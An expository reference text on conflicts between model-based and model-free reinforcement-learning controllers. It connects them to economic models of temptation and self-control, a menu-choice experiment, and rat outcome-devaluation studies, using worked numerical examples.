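# Estimation Disagreement and Conflict of Interest Between Reinforcement-Learning Controllers

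## Two controllers, one reward, and two kinds of disagreement

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from reward, without being told the right action. The agent may be a computer program or a robot, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same theory to describe how rats and people choose. An agent can plan, using a model of the world to work out what each action would lead to, or it can look up how well each action has turned out before. An agent that does both needs a rule for when the two methods point to different actions.

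Habit and planning often disagree in ordinary life. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of someone who has agreed to buy toilet paper on the way home from work. Planning would take them to the shop first, but habit would take them straight home. Nothing in the example requires two selves, though many writers would describe it as a struggle between an impulsive self and a prudent one. The person who arrives home without the toilet paper wanted it all along and took the wrong route. Neuroscientists and economists disagree about whether all clashes between habit and planning are mistakes of this sort, or whether some involve conflicting aims.

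### Reward, value and the discount factor

At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and takes one of the actions available there. The action yields a reward, which is a single number, and leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's task is to maximise its total reward over the long run, so an action that yields no reward now can still be the best.

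Most versions of the theory shrink later rewards before adding them up. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the total from now on is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step late counts as 9. With γ = 0.3 it counts as 3, and with γ = 0 it counts as nothing. A lower discount factor therefore means a shorter horizon. The discount factor is part of what the agent is maximising, just as the reward is, though it can be mistaken for a technical setting. Two systems that add up the same rewards with different discount factors have different objectives.

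The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. For choosing, the more useful quantity is the value of an action in a state, Q(s, a): the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Its definition refers back to itself:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability that s′ follows, R is the reward for that transition, and "max" picks out the best action a′ in s′. So the value of an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that had the correct Q for every action could choose perfectly by taking the action with the largest Q in each state, without looking ahead.

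Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a path. The near branch leads to a bush worth 4, where the walk ends. The far branch gives no immediate reward but leads to an orchard, where the agent can pick fruit worth 10 or leave with nothing, and either choice ends the walk. Let γ be 0.9. In the orchard, picking has a value of 10 and leaving has a value of 0. At the fork, the near branch has a value of 4 and the far branch has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should take the far branch.

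### Two ways of arriving at Q

A controller is a part of an agent that evaluates actions and can determine what the agent does. The model-based controller, or planner, has a map of the example that records where each branch leads and what reward each action gives. At the fork, it simulates taking the far branch and then each of the two actions in the orchard, and discounts the larger reward to get 9. It stores no values, so if the map's reward for the fruit changes from 10 to 2, the next calculation gives 1.8 and the planner recommends the bush instead.

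The model-free controller has no map. It keeps a table of cached values, one for each action in each state, and corrects an entry whenever the agent takes that action. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which compares an old estimate with a slightly better informed one a step later. In the version called Q-learning the correction is

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

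where r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. The correction uses the same reward and the same discounted "best next action" as the definition of Q, except that the learner has to take the value of the next state from its own table, which may be wrong.

Suppose every cached value starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks each branch once per round, always picking the fruit when it reaches the orchard. The cached values then change as follows.

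| Rounds completed | Near branch | Far branch | Picking, in the orchard | Higher at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | near |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 7.50 | near |
| 3 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 8.75 | far |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6.19 | 9.38 | far |
| True value | 4 | 9 | 10 | far |

The controllers disagree for two rounds. The learner recommends the bush and the planner recommends the orchard, although both use the same reward and discount factor. They disagree because the learner's cached values update backwards one step at a time. The first visit raises the cached value of picking the fruit, and the second walk passes some of that increase back to the far branch. By the third round, the two controllers agree.

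The disagreement may not disappear so quickly, or at all. A learner that always took the action with the higher cached value would hold 2 for near and 0 for far after the first round, and take the near branch from then on. The entry for near would climb towards 4 while the entry for far stayed at 0, because a cached value changes only with new experience of the action. Q-learning reaches the true values in a finite, unchanging world only if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

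The planner can also be wrong. If a flood has emptied the orchard and nobody has updated the planner's map, the learner will have the better estimate after a few walks that find no fruit. Even a correct map may be too large to search fully. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) model animal choice with these two controllers in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They add computational noise at every step of the planner's search to represent the branches that a real planner has to skip. The learner avoids this noise because it only has to recall cached values, but it makes slower use of experience. Which controller to trust therefore depends on how much experience the agent has and how deep the search must go.

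### One set of aims or two

In the model of Daw and colleagues, both controllers estimate the same quantity, Q(s, a). Because reward is 0 or 1, comes at the end of a trial, and is not discounted, Q(s, a) is the probability that the agent will eventually be rewarded if it takes action a in state s and chooses optimally from then on. Arbitration, the rule that decides between the controllers, favours the less uncertain estimate. Daw and colleagues contrast this with an idea from economics, in which impulsive or emotional influences interfere with a rational planner. They write that "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends", and that in the right circumstances the caching controller achieves those ends better than the planner does.

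The model assumes that the two controllers share the same goals, and the simulations could not have shown otherwise, because the equations define only one quantity to estimate. The evidence can show that this assumption is enough, since the model reproduces, without a second set of goals, the conditions under which trained rats keep working for a food they no longer want. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) make roughly this claim in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, where they say that one can explain the animal data well by assuming that the controllers share their goals and differ only in the information they use.

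The economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue described a conflict of interest instead in a 2004 working paper. They divide the mind into a deliberative system and an affective one. As Dayan and colleagues summarise them, the deliberative system has both long-term and short-term goals, while the affective system has only short-term ones. According to *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019), the affective system maximises gratification, and the deliberative system maximises "rational" utility minus a penalty for the willpower needed to move behaviour away from what the affective system would choose. Better information would not resolve this conflict, because the affective system would give next year no weight even if it could forecast it perfectly.

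Part of this disagreement may be about labels. In 2005 Daw and colleagues identified the economists' impulsive influence with the caching controller. A year later Dayan and colleagues, who included all three of the earlier authors, instead matched the affective system to inborn reactions such as approaching food, and objected that the economists' scheme blurs the line between habit and planning. If the later matching is right, the claim about separate short-term aims is not about cached values. One could then accept it for the inborn reactions, though Dayan and colleagues do not, and still hold that habit and planning serve a single goal.

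In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) offers a way to get from the first position to the second. He models a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own reward function, and suggests that a difference in learning methods is a "plausible foundation" for that assumption. In his example, a dieter eats a few donuts, and a model-free system learns that they are delicious. It does not learn the harm of breaking the diet, because that harm lies far in the future, but a planner can take it into account.

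This is a reasonable account of why the two systems behave differently, but it does not establish that they have different rewards. The harm from breaking the diet is missing from the donut's cached value, just as the fruit was missing from the far branch's value after one round. If that harm is part of the reward the learner is supposed to predict, then the cached value is too high by the learner's own standard. This is an error even if it lasts a lifetime, which it may. Months pass between the eating and the harm, and if the states in between carry no trace of the donut, repetition will never connect the two. Peysakhovich does not press the point very hard, since his paper leaves the dynamics of learning aside and takes both reward functions as fixed.

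Treating the fast system as if it had its own reward may still work well for someone who only wants to predict what the dieter will eat this week. It becomes misleading when the question is what would change the dieter's behaviour, or which system should control it.

Economists have also built models in which the two systems share aims. Embrey describes a 2013 working paper by Cunningham in which two systems have identical preferences but each holds private information. The resulting inconsistencies vanish if the systems solve a problem jointly, and the biases shrink with experience. Embrey finds that models in this literature generally attribute faulty judgements to private information, and impatience and related behaviour to conflicting motives. The one exception he reports is a model by Brocas and Carrillo, which derives a form of impatience from two systems with aligned preferences and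 unequal information. Embrey considers its assumptions implausible, and he may be right, but the learner that settles on the near branch makes the same point more simply. It always takes 4 now over 10 later, so an observer would call it impatient even though its discount factor is 0.9.

### The full-information test

An *estimation disagreement* is a difference in recommended action that would vanish if both controllers knew the true values under their own objectives. A *conflict of interest* is a difference that remains when both are fully informed and make no errors. "Interest" here means only an objective, which consists of a reward and a discount factor. The term does not imply that a controller feels or wants anything, and Peysakhovich gives a similar warning about his own use of desires and conflict.

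The cases below use a test of this reference's own to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. We first suppose that both controllers are fully informed and free of error. We then check whether one of them would still gain, by its own objective, if an option that the other would choose were removed. If so, there is a genuine temptation structure. The second step borrows from economics, where a preference for fewer options is the mark of temptation.

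The order of the steps matters, as the fork shows. After two rounds the learner would take the near branch, so the planner would already gain from a fence across it, because the agent would then collect 9 instead of 4 by the planner's calculation. An error can therefore create a reason to restrict the agent's options. Once the learner's table is corrected, both controllers recommend the far branch and neither gains from the fence, which shows that the disagreement was one of estimation.

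If the rewards stay the same but the learner's discount factor is 0.3, its true value for the far branch is 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 4 for the near one. The learner will recommend the bush however often it visits the orchard, and that recommendation is correct for its objective. The planner, still at 0.9, still gains 5 from the fence, but now no correction to the learner's estimates removes the gain. The two branches have equal value for the learner at γ = 0.4. Above that, a fully informed learner agrees with the planner even though their discount factors differ, so a difference in objectives does not always produce a conflict over a particular choice.

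The test is also symmetrical. When the planner is in charge, the short-horizon learner would gain 1, by its own measure, from a fence across the far branch. The test can show that two interests are opposed, but not which is the agent's true interest. That takes a further argument, and writers who describe prudent and tempted selves often assume the answer without making one.

Two informed controllers may recommend different actions of equal value. This is not a conflict of interest, because neither gains by removing the other's option. When there are more than two options, removing the other controller's first choice may only lead to its second choice, which could be even worse, so the test must allow for removing several options together. The gain must also reflect what the agent would actually do, which depends on the arbitration rule. A controller gains nothing by removing an option that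 the other recommends but can never bring about.

A more serious difficulty is identifying a controller's objective. If its choices define its objective, then it never errs, and every disagreement becomes a conflict of interest. Bernheim and Rangel, for example, model addiction by treating consumption in a "hot" state of craving as a mistake, because addicts often regard it as one. Embrey objects that this contradicts revealed preference, the principle that choices show what a person prefers. An artificial learner's reward and discount factor are written in its update rule, so researchers can read them without observing its choices. These determine the values that the learner would reach with enough experience, and therefore what counts as an error. For rats and people, researchers have to infer both from behaviour, so a verdict under the test is only as reliable as that inference.

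Experience can correct a mistaken estimate, but it won't remove a disagreement caused by different horizons. Four or five guided walks to the orchard will correct the mistaken learner at the fork, while the short-horizon learner could still recommend the bush after a thousand trips. The cases therefore begin with two controllers that share one reward and one discount factor, where the test should find only error. They then change one thing at a time: the chance of a slip at the moment of choice, the freedom to choose any action, the accuracy of the reward signal, and finally the horizon.

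## A dieter choosing a restaurant, and the economic definition of temptation

The full-information test is whether one controller would gain if an option disappeared. Economists can look for such gains by letting a person choose between menus, without knowing anything about the person's controllers. For example, a dieter might pick a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. If the dieter avoids a restaurant only because it also serves burgers, then just having burgers available does the dieter some harm.

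David Kreps introduced this two-stage setting in 1979, for nearly the opposite purpose. Someone who expects to order the best dish at lunchtime should value a restaurant by its best dish alone. The value W of a menu x is then

W(x) = max u(p)

where p runs over the dishes on the menu and u(p) measures how good each one is. An extra dish either improves such a menu or makes no difference to it. Kreps wanted to explain why people sometimes pay to keep their options open. Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, gives the example of choosing now between cocoa and lemonade for a day six months away. Cocoa is worth 3 if that day is windy and 1 if it is sunny, while lemonade is worth 1 and 2. If wind and sun are equally likely, cocoa alone is worth 2 and lemonade alone 1.5, but a menu with both is worth 2.5, because the drinker will see the weather before choosing.

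Neither idea explains why the dieter wants fewer options. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) was the first paper to use menus to study this wish.

### Paying to resist, and giving in

Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu with two functions instead of one:

W(x) = max [u(p) + v(p)] − max v(q)

Both maxima are taken over the dishes on the menu. On a menu with a single dish, the two v terms cancel and leave u, so u ranks the dishes as the dieter would if they could commit to one in the morning. The function v describes the urges the dieter feels at lunchtime. At lunch, the dieter orders the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two rankings. Gul and Pesendorfer define the cost of self-control as the gap between the highest v on the menu and the v of the dish ordered.

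Dean illustrates the formula with a salad (u = 4, v = 0), a fish dish (u = 2, v = 1) and a burger (u = 1, v = 4).

| Menu | Dish ordered | Its u + v | Highest v on the menu | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | fish | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Burger | burger | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Salad, fish | salad | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Salad, burger | burger | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The dieter would rather have a menu with only salad than either of the two longer menus, so both the fish and the burger are temptations in the menu sense. When fish is on the menu, the dieter still orders salad but loses 1 through the effort of resisting. When the burger is on the menu, the dieter gives in without any effort to resist and ends up with a meal worth 1 instead of 4. Someone who saw only what the dieter ate would notice only the loss from the burger.

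If we multiply every v by a number k, resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by k instead of 1, so the menu of salad and fish is worth 4 − k until k reaches 2. Beyond that, the dieter orders the fish, and the menu is worth 2 however strong the urge becomes. As k grows without limit, the dieter always orders the most tempting dish, and in the morning judges the menu by the u of that dish. In this way Gul and Pesendorfer recover the model of Robert Strotz, who in 1955 described people who foresee that their later selves will choose by a different ranking. In the Strotz limit, commitment has value only for people who expect to give in.

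The short-horizon learner at the fork fits the Strotz limit if it is in charge. Let u be the planner's values for the near and far branches (4 and 9) and v the learner's (4 and 3). A fence across the near branch is then worth 5 to the planner, as before. Under the self-control formula, the agent would add the two sets of values, get 8 and 12, and take the far branch, but the fence would still be worth 1. That remaining 1 depends on an extra assumption, that having the near branch available makes the agent worse off even when it doesn't take it. Adding the recommendations of two controllers is an ordinary arbitration rule, and an agent that did only this would lose nothing by passing the near branch.

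The two models also treat welfare differently. In Strotz's model, the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences, so removing the burger helps one at the other's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that it can therefore never count as a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter has a single set of preferences, defined over menus, and is better off without the burger. This avoids the question of which self should count, but I doubt it answers it. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, observe that the conflict between morning and lunchtime has moved within lunchtime, between what the dieter orders (u + v) and what the dieter feels drawn to (v).

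### Set betweenness

Nobody observes u or v directly, but an axiom called set betweenness connects them to behaviour. Under this axiom, if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. The salad alone is worth 4, the fish alone 2, and the two together 3, which satisfies the axiom. Kreps's standard chooser would value the combined menu at exactly 4. The cocoa drinker violates the axiom by valuing a combined menu above both of its parts.

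Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus satisfies set betweenness, together with standard assumptions about consistency, continuity and gambles, exactly when their formula reproduces that ranking for some u and v. With a weaker continuity assumption, the theorem also covers the Strotz limit. Set betweenness rests on the idea that options can be ranked by how tempting they are, and that only the most tempting one on the menu matters.

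Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this idea excludes ordinary temptations. Their dieter wants to eat broccoli but may crave either something sweet or something salty, with equal probability. In their example, a menu with only broccoli is worth 3. Adding chocolate cake lowers its value to 1.5, because the dieter gives in only if the sweet craving strikes. Adding crisps instead has the same effect. With both snacks on the menu, the dieter gives in to either craving, so the menu is worth 0. Set betweenness rules this out, because it requires a menu that combines two menus worth 1.5 to be worth 1.5 too. Gul and Pesendorfer had mentioned that temptations might accumulate, but set the possibility aside to keep their model close to the standard one.

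In a second example, a dieter who can't avoid having ice cream in the house may also want low-fat frozen yogurt there, as a less harmful way to satisfy the same craving. The same dieter may prefer having both broccoli and yogurt to having only yogurt. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the second preference implies that the dieter would certainly choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt could only increase temptation. Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker requirements. Every menu must contain an item that the agent would be at least as happy to commit to as to have the whole menu, and any item that improves a menu must be one that the agent would sometimes choose.

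I find the objection convincing as a description of dieters. It matters less for the question of objectives, because the more general model still has one ranking for commitments and explains the wish for smaller menus by adding other rankings. It allows several versions of v and uncertainty about which will apply.

### How different the two rankings must be

In this setting there is an exact answer to the question of how far u and v must differ before a temptation appears. Gul and Pesendorfer state that an agent has no preference for commitment at any menu if and only if u is constant or

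v = αu + β, with α zero or positive.

One direction follows from substituting αu + β for v, which gives W(x) = (1 + α) max u + β − α max u − β = max u, the standard chooser's formula. If u is constant, every menu has the same value, so there is nothing to gain by committing.

Conversely, outside these cases some menu always contains a temptation, even if u and v rank salad, fish and burger in the same order. If v were 4, 3 and 0 instead of Dean's numbers, while u stayed at 4, 2 and 1, no dish would tempt the dieter away from a better one. But the options in this theory include gambles. A coin toss between salad and burger has a u of 2.5 and a v of 2, while the fish has a u of 2 and a v of 3, so the fish tempts the dieter away from the coin toss. The toss alone is worth 2.5, and a menu with both is worth 2. When α is negative, so that v ranks options in the reverse order of u, every menu whose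 options differ in u is worth less than its best option alone.

Two controllers that measure the same total in different units never create a temptation. If the relative spacing of their values differs, some menu will create one, though the agent may never meet that menu. At the fork, a learner with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the branches at 4 and 5, while the planner values them at 4 and 9. Both rank the branches in the same order, and any two values can be rescaled to match any other two in the same order, so these controllers have no conflict until a third option appears.

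The exact condition depends on independence, the assumption about gambles that mixing two options with a common third one does not change their ranking. *Mixture-betweenness* (Payró, 2025) weakens this assumption to allow for an investor who fears missing out only when the sums are large. When the payoffs are small, this investor is happy to decide later between a safe and a risky investment, but when they are large, the investor would rather deal with a company that offers only the safe one. Independence rules this out because it requires the wish for commitment to be the same in both cases.

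### The same menu choices for other reasons

The formula does not require v to be a second objective. If we replace v in the Strotz model with the inexperienced learner's cached values after two rounds at the fork, the planner ranks the menus exactly as it does when the learner has a short horizon. Menu choices show that the later chooser ranks the options differently, but either a mistake or a separate objective can explain the difference.

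Economists have deliberately applied the formula to mistakes. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, a survey of the field, describe work by Larry Epstein in which u and v share the same tastes and differ only in the probabilities they use. Someone buying flood insurance knows that floods in the next town have no bearing on their own risk, but feels drawn to a higher estimate when that town floods. If the calm estimate is 2 per cent, the alarmed one is 10 per cent, and the two carry equal weight, they insure as if the risk were 6 per cent. They might well want to fix their policy beforehand. This is temptation under the menu definition but an estimation disagreement under the full-information test, because it would vanish if both rankings used the true probability. Lipman and Pesendorfer note that, as of 2011, there was no evidence that people with distorted beliefs seek commitment.

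The ranking v does not have to be the less virtuous one, either. The survey also describes an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, who let 40 people either divide 10 dollars with a stranger or take 9 dollars without the stranger finding out about the choice. Eleven took the 9 dollars, though they could have kept all 10 by giving the stranger nothing. In the model, these people feel a pull towards generosity and pay a dollar to escape it. Assuming that u belongs to the prudent self would therefore mean counting generosity as the lapse.

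So far the agent has known its own v. Commitment can harm an agent that does not. Dean gives the example of a dieter who prefers salad (u = 5, v = 0) to a burger (u = 1), and believes that the burger's v is 5 when it is really 9. The dieter signs a contract to pay 2 dollars for every burger eaten, which lowers the burger's u and v by 2 each. The dieter therefore expects to choose the salad. But at lunchtime the burger's u + v is 6 and the salad's is 5, so the dieter eats the burger and pays the fine, which leaves a u of −1 instead of the 1 it would have been without the contract. Misjudgements like this seem to be common. Lipman and Pesendorfer report a study of three American health clubs by Della Vigna and Malmendier, in which members on a 70-dollar monthly contract came about four times a month, paying roughly 17 dollars a visit when they could have paid 10.

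### Self-control as a risk of losing control

Even where v is a real urge, the cost of resisting it may be something else. Bénabou and Pycia show that the same ranking of menus arises if resisting costs nothing but sometimes fails. Let x be the option with the highest u + v and y the one with the highest v. Suppose that the agent gives in and takes y with probability

[v(y) − v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)]

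and otherwise takes x. For the salad and the fish this is (1 − 0) / (4 − 2), or one half. A dieter who eats salad half the time and fish half the time gets an average u of 3, exactly what Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives to a dieter who always eats the salad and suffers for it.

Bénabou and Pycia derive this probability from a contest between two parts of the person, the Planner and the Doer. (The Planner is the part with long-term interests, not one that plans using a model of the world.) The Doer cares only about v, and the Planner cares about u + v. Each exerts effort and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. When the choice is between salad and fish, each has 1 to gain from winning, so they exert equal effort and win equally often. If the Doer had more to gain, it would exert more effort, and the dieter would give in more often. The morning dieter ignores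 this effort and cares only about what gets eaten.

In that version the chance of giving in has to be worked out afresh for every menu. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, showed how to use one source of chance for all menus. Their "random Strotz" agent always chooses by its lunchtime ranking and never resists, but that ranking varies from day to day. It is given by v + Au, where A is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a high A means a mild craving. The salad then scores 4A and the fish 1 + 2A, so the dieter orders salad whenever A is above one half, and the average u is again 3. The burger scores 4 + A, which is always more than the salad, so the menu of salad and burger is worth 1, as it should be.

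The match holds for any menu. Let M(A) be the highest value of v + Au on the menu. When A rises a little, M(A) rises by that amount times the u of the dish chosen. Adding up the u of the chosen dish over all values of A from 0 to 1 therefore gives M(1) − M(0) = max [u + v] − max v, which is the original formula. For salad and fish, M rises from 1 to 4. So every menu ranking that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits an agent with no self-control and a variable appetite. The reverse does not hold, since the plain Strotz model is a random Strotz model without the randomness.

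The two accounts predict different choices at lunchtime. The self-control dieter faced with salad and fish orders salad every day, and the random one orders it half the time. Dekel and Lipman conclude that economists need to observe both choices of menus and choices from them. The distinction also matters for controllers, because an agent that sometimes gives in looks much like one that sometimes slips, and a later case shows that slips alone can make commitment worthwhile.

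### A story that people paid not to read

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, collected both kinds of choice in a laboratory at New York University. Her 120 subjects first wrote about an incredible or strange event from their lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then learned that they would spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they would have to give the last number, earning 2 dollars for each right answer. Reading the chosen story during the task meant giving up the pay for one of the five answers.

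Before the task, the subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert gave every subject a 50% chance of receiving the free choice, whatever their ranking, so that she could see what people did when given a choice they had not wanted. Otherwise, a lottery assigned them a menu, with better odds for those they had ranked higher. She also asked how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher one, and had them guess what someone with the same ranking would do if free to choose.

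In the first ranking, 43 subjects (35.8 per cent) put no access first, free choice second and certain access last, as someone would who expects to resist temptation but only with effort. The share fell to 23.3 per cent when Toussaert counted only the preferences that people would pay for, still above the 7.7 per cent that random ranking would have produced. Only 2.5 per cent showed the plain Strotz pattern, in which free choice is no better than certain access because the person expects to give in. About a third ranked free choice first, which Kreps's theory allows.

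Of the 43, all but one guessed that a person like them would leave the story alone. Twenty-seven of them later faced the free choice and one read it, compared with a quarter of the other subjects who faced that choice. A random Strotz account would fit these figures only if the chance of giving in were very small. It would also predict that people pay more for commitment when they think they are more likely to read the story, but Toussaert found no sign of this. Members of the self-control group who said they were interested in the story would, however, pay more to remove it, an average of 20 cents against 7 cents for the rest. The group and the sums are small, but the evidence favours the explanation that these subjects wanted to avoid having to resist the story, rather than that they feared giving in.

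It is less clear what the cost consists of. Subjects who could not reach the story got all five answers right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those with a free choice. The gap shrinks and becomes only marginally significant once Toussaert accounts for how subjects' rankings partly determined which menu they got, and she warns that the sample was too small to measure the gap well. If the gap is real, the story was a distraction that cost the average subject about 80 cents in wrong answers. Someone who cared only about the money and expected their attention to wander could then want the story gone without having a second ranking of the outcomes.

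The setting also made temptation easier to resist. The task lasted 45 minutes, giving in had a stated price, and the subjects made all their choices within two hours. Toussaert suggests that longer and less predictable situations might produce more reversals. The subjects also did not read a sample story and then rank the menus again, which might have shown whether they were curious because they had misjudged how good the story would be.

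## A rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants

Experiments on rats can distinguish mistakes from different aims better than menu choices can, because an experimenter can change how much a rat values a food and then see which of its actions change. Much of the evidence that animals have two controllers comes from this procedure, called outcome devaluation.

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early successful experiment by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When the experimenters returned the lever, rats that refused the pellet they had worked for pressed less than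 rats that refused the free one.

The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without food, they had to combine two facts learned at different times to know to stop pressing: that the lever produces this pellet, and that this pellet is now repellent. A planner can combine them in its model. The cached value of pressing does not change, because the rats had not pressed the lever since the food became repellent.

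### Long training, second levers and brain damage

Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* describes a procedure in which rats learn to press a lever for food, with moderate training lasting about four daily sessions and extensive training about 15. Once the rats dislike the food, those with moderate training press much less, while those with extensive training often keep pressing. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots an experiment that compared rats after 120 and 360 rewards. At the start of the test, the effect of devaluing the food depended on the amount of training, but all the rats pressed less as the test went on without food.

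Whether devaluation reduces pressing depends on the schedule of rewards as well as their number. Before 1981, several attempts to find an effect of devaluation had failed, and Perez and Dickinson point out that all of them used interval schedules. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster soon stops bringing more food. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of success, so pressing more always brings more food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules for the chance of reward per press, and devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

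Training rats with a second lever can also prevent the habit. Kosaki and Dickinson gave one group of rats a choice between two levers on interval schedules, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. These rats pressed less for the devalued food even when only one lever was available in the test. A second group had a single lever on the same schedule and received the other food for free. These rats pressed just as much after devaluation.

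Rats can even show both patterns within a few seconds. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the experimenters later tested them on a full stomach, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

Lesion experiments suggest that different brain circuits produce the two patterns. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reports that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain, keeps rats sensitive to devaluation even after extended training, while damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes habits appear early. Two areas at the front of the brain show a similar contrast. Rats with prelimbic damage ignore devaluation after both short and long training, while rats with infralimbic damage respond to it after both. Each rat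 in that experiment had earned about 500 rewards on one lever and 50 on another, so the experiment compared long and short training within the same animals.

A rat that fails the test has not necessarily formed a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that a confused or forgetful rat would also keep pressing the lever, as would one that could not connect the lever with its dislike of the food. This is a serious problem for the prelimbic result, but less so for cases where damage makes rats more sensitive to devaluation, which confusion is unlikely to cause. They suggest that rats in those cases become more sensitive because habits are fast, and removing them gives the planner time to finish.

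Researchers also disagree about how reliably long training produces habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) says the effect has been replicated repeatedly in animals and humans, while *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many studies found no habit after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), even after at least 100 sessions, giving rats free access to alcohol reduced how much they pressed for it. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022) reports no evidence of habit in rats that had practised a five-step sequence twice a day.

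The human evidence is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues found that people with extensive training, unlike those with little, kept responding for a devalued food. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) lists three failed attempts to replicate this effect of training and reports a preregistered experiment with money that also found no effect. It suggests that many apparent habits in this procedure arise because the devaluation failed and people still wanted the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), three days of overtraining did not change how much people reduced their responding once it began to count against them. The classic effect therefore seems to depend on particular conditions, and is clearest in rats with one lever, one food and an interval schedule.

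### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

Daw and colleagues explain the pattern by working out which controller should be more accurate in each situation. Their simulated rat has to press a lever to deliver food and then enter the magazine, the compartment where the food lands. It gets nothing if it enters before pressing or if it presses twice.

The planner represents the task as a tree of states and actions. At first it treats every transition as equally likely, and it revises these probabilities as the rat acts. To evaluate a press, it searches forward through the tree to the food. A single experience anywhere in the tree can therefore change the values of all the actions that lead there, so the planner learns quickly. Its uncertainty comes from possible errors in the tree and from computational noise in each step of the search.

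The model-free controller, or cache, also tracks how uncertain each cached value is. Information about the food is slow to reach the lever's cached value, as it was at the fork in the path, so the cache is more uncertain than the planner early in training. But the cache avoids the noise that searching adds, however far away the food is.

Both controllers also give less weight to old experience because the task may have changed. Their estimates therefore remain uncertain even after unlimited training. This discounting harms the cache's estimates more, because the cache needs more experience to make good ones.

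For each action, the arbitration rule uses whichever of the two value estimates has the lower variance. The agent then chooses partly at random, favoring actions with higher values. The invented figures below show how this rule can produce the rats' pattern of behavior. They assume that each step of search adds 0.004 to the planner's variance, and that a press is two steps from the food and a magazine entry is one step away.

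| Training | Action | Planner's variance (tree + search) | Cache's variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | press | 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.018 | 0.030 | planner |
| Short | enter magazine | 0.010 + 0.004 = 0.014 | 0.030 | planner |
| Long | press | 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.012 | 0.010 | cache |
| Long | enter magazine | 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 | 0.010 | planner |
| Long, two actions and two foods | press | 0.005 + 0.008 = 0.013 | 0.016 | planner |

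The cache controls only the well-practised action further from the food. Adding a second action and a second food spreads the same amount of experience more thinly, which hurts the cache more than the planner. Daw and colleagues simulated the simpler task 250 times and the two-food task 1,000 times, and reproduced all these results. They aimed to match the qualitative pattern, not the exact pressing rates. They concede that the evidence about magazine entry is less persuasive, since few experiments have measured it after long training.

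Some actions respond to devaluation only if the rat has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn the food's new worth. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the planner's estimates more certain, so the planner takes control from the cache. If they are right, rats with a disabled cache should not need the taste, and finding that they do could count against the model.

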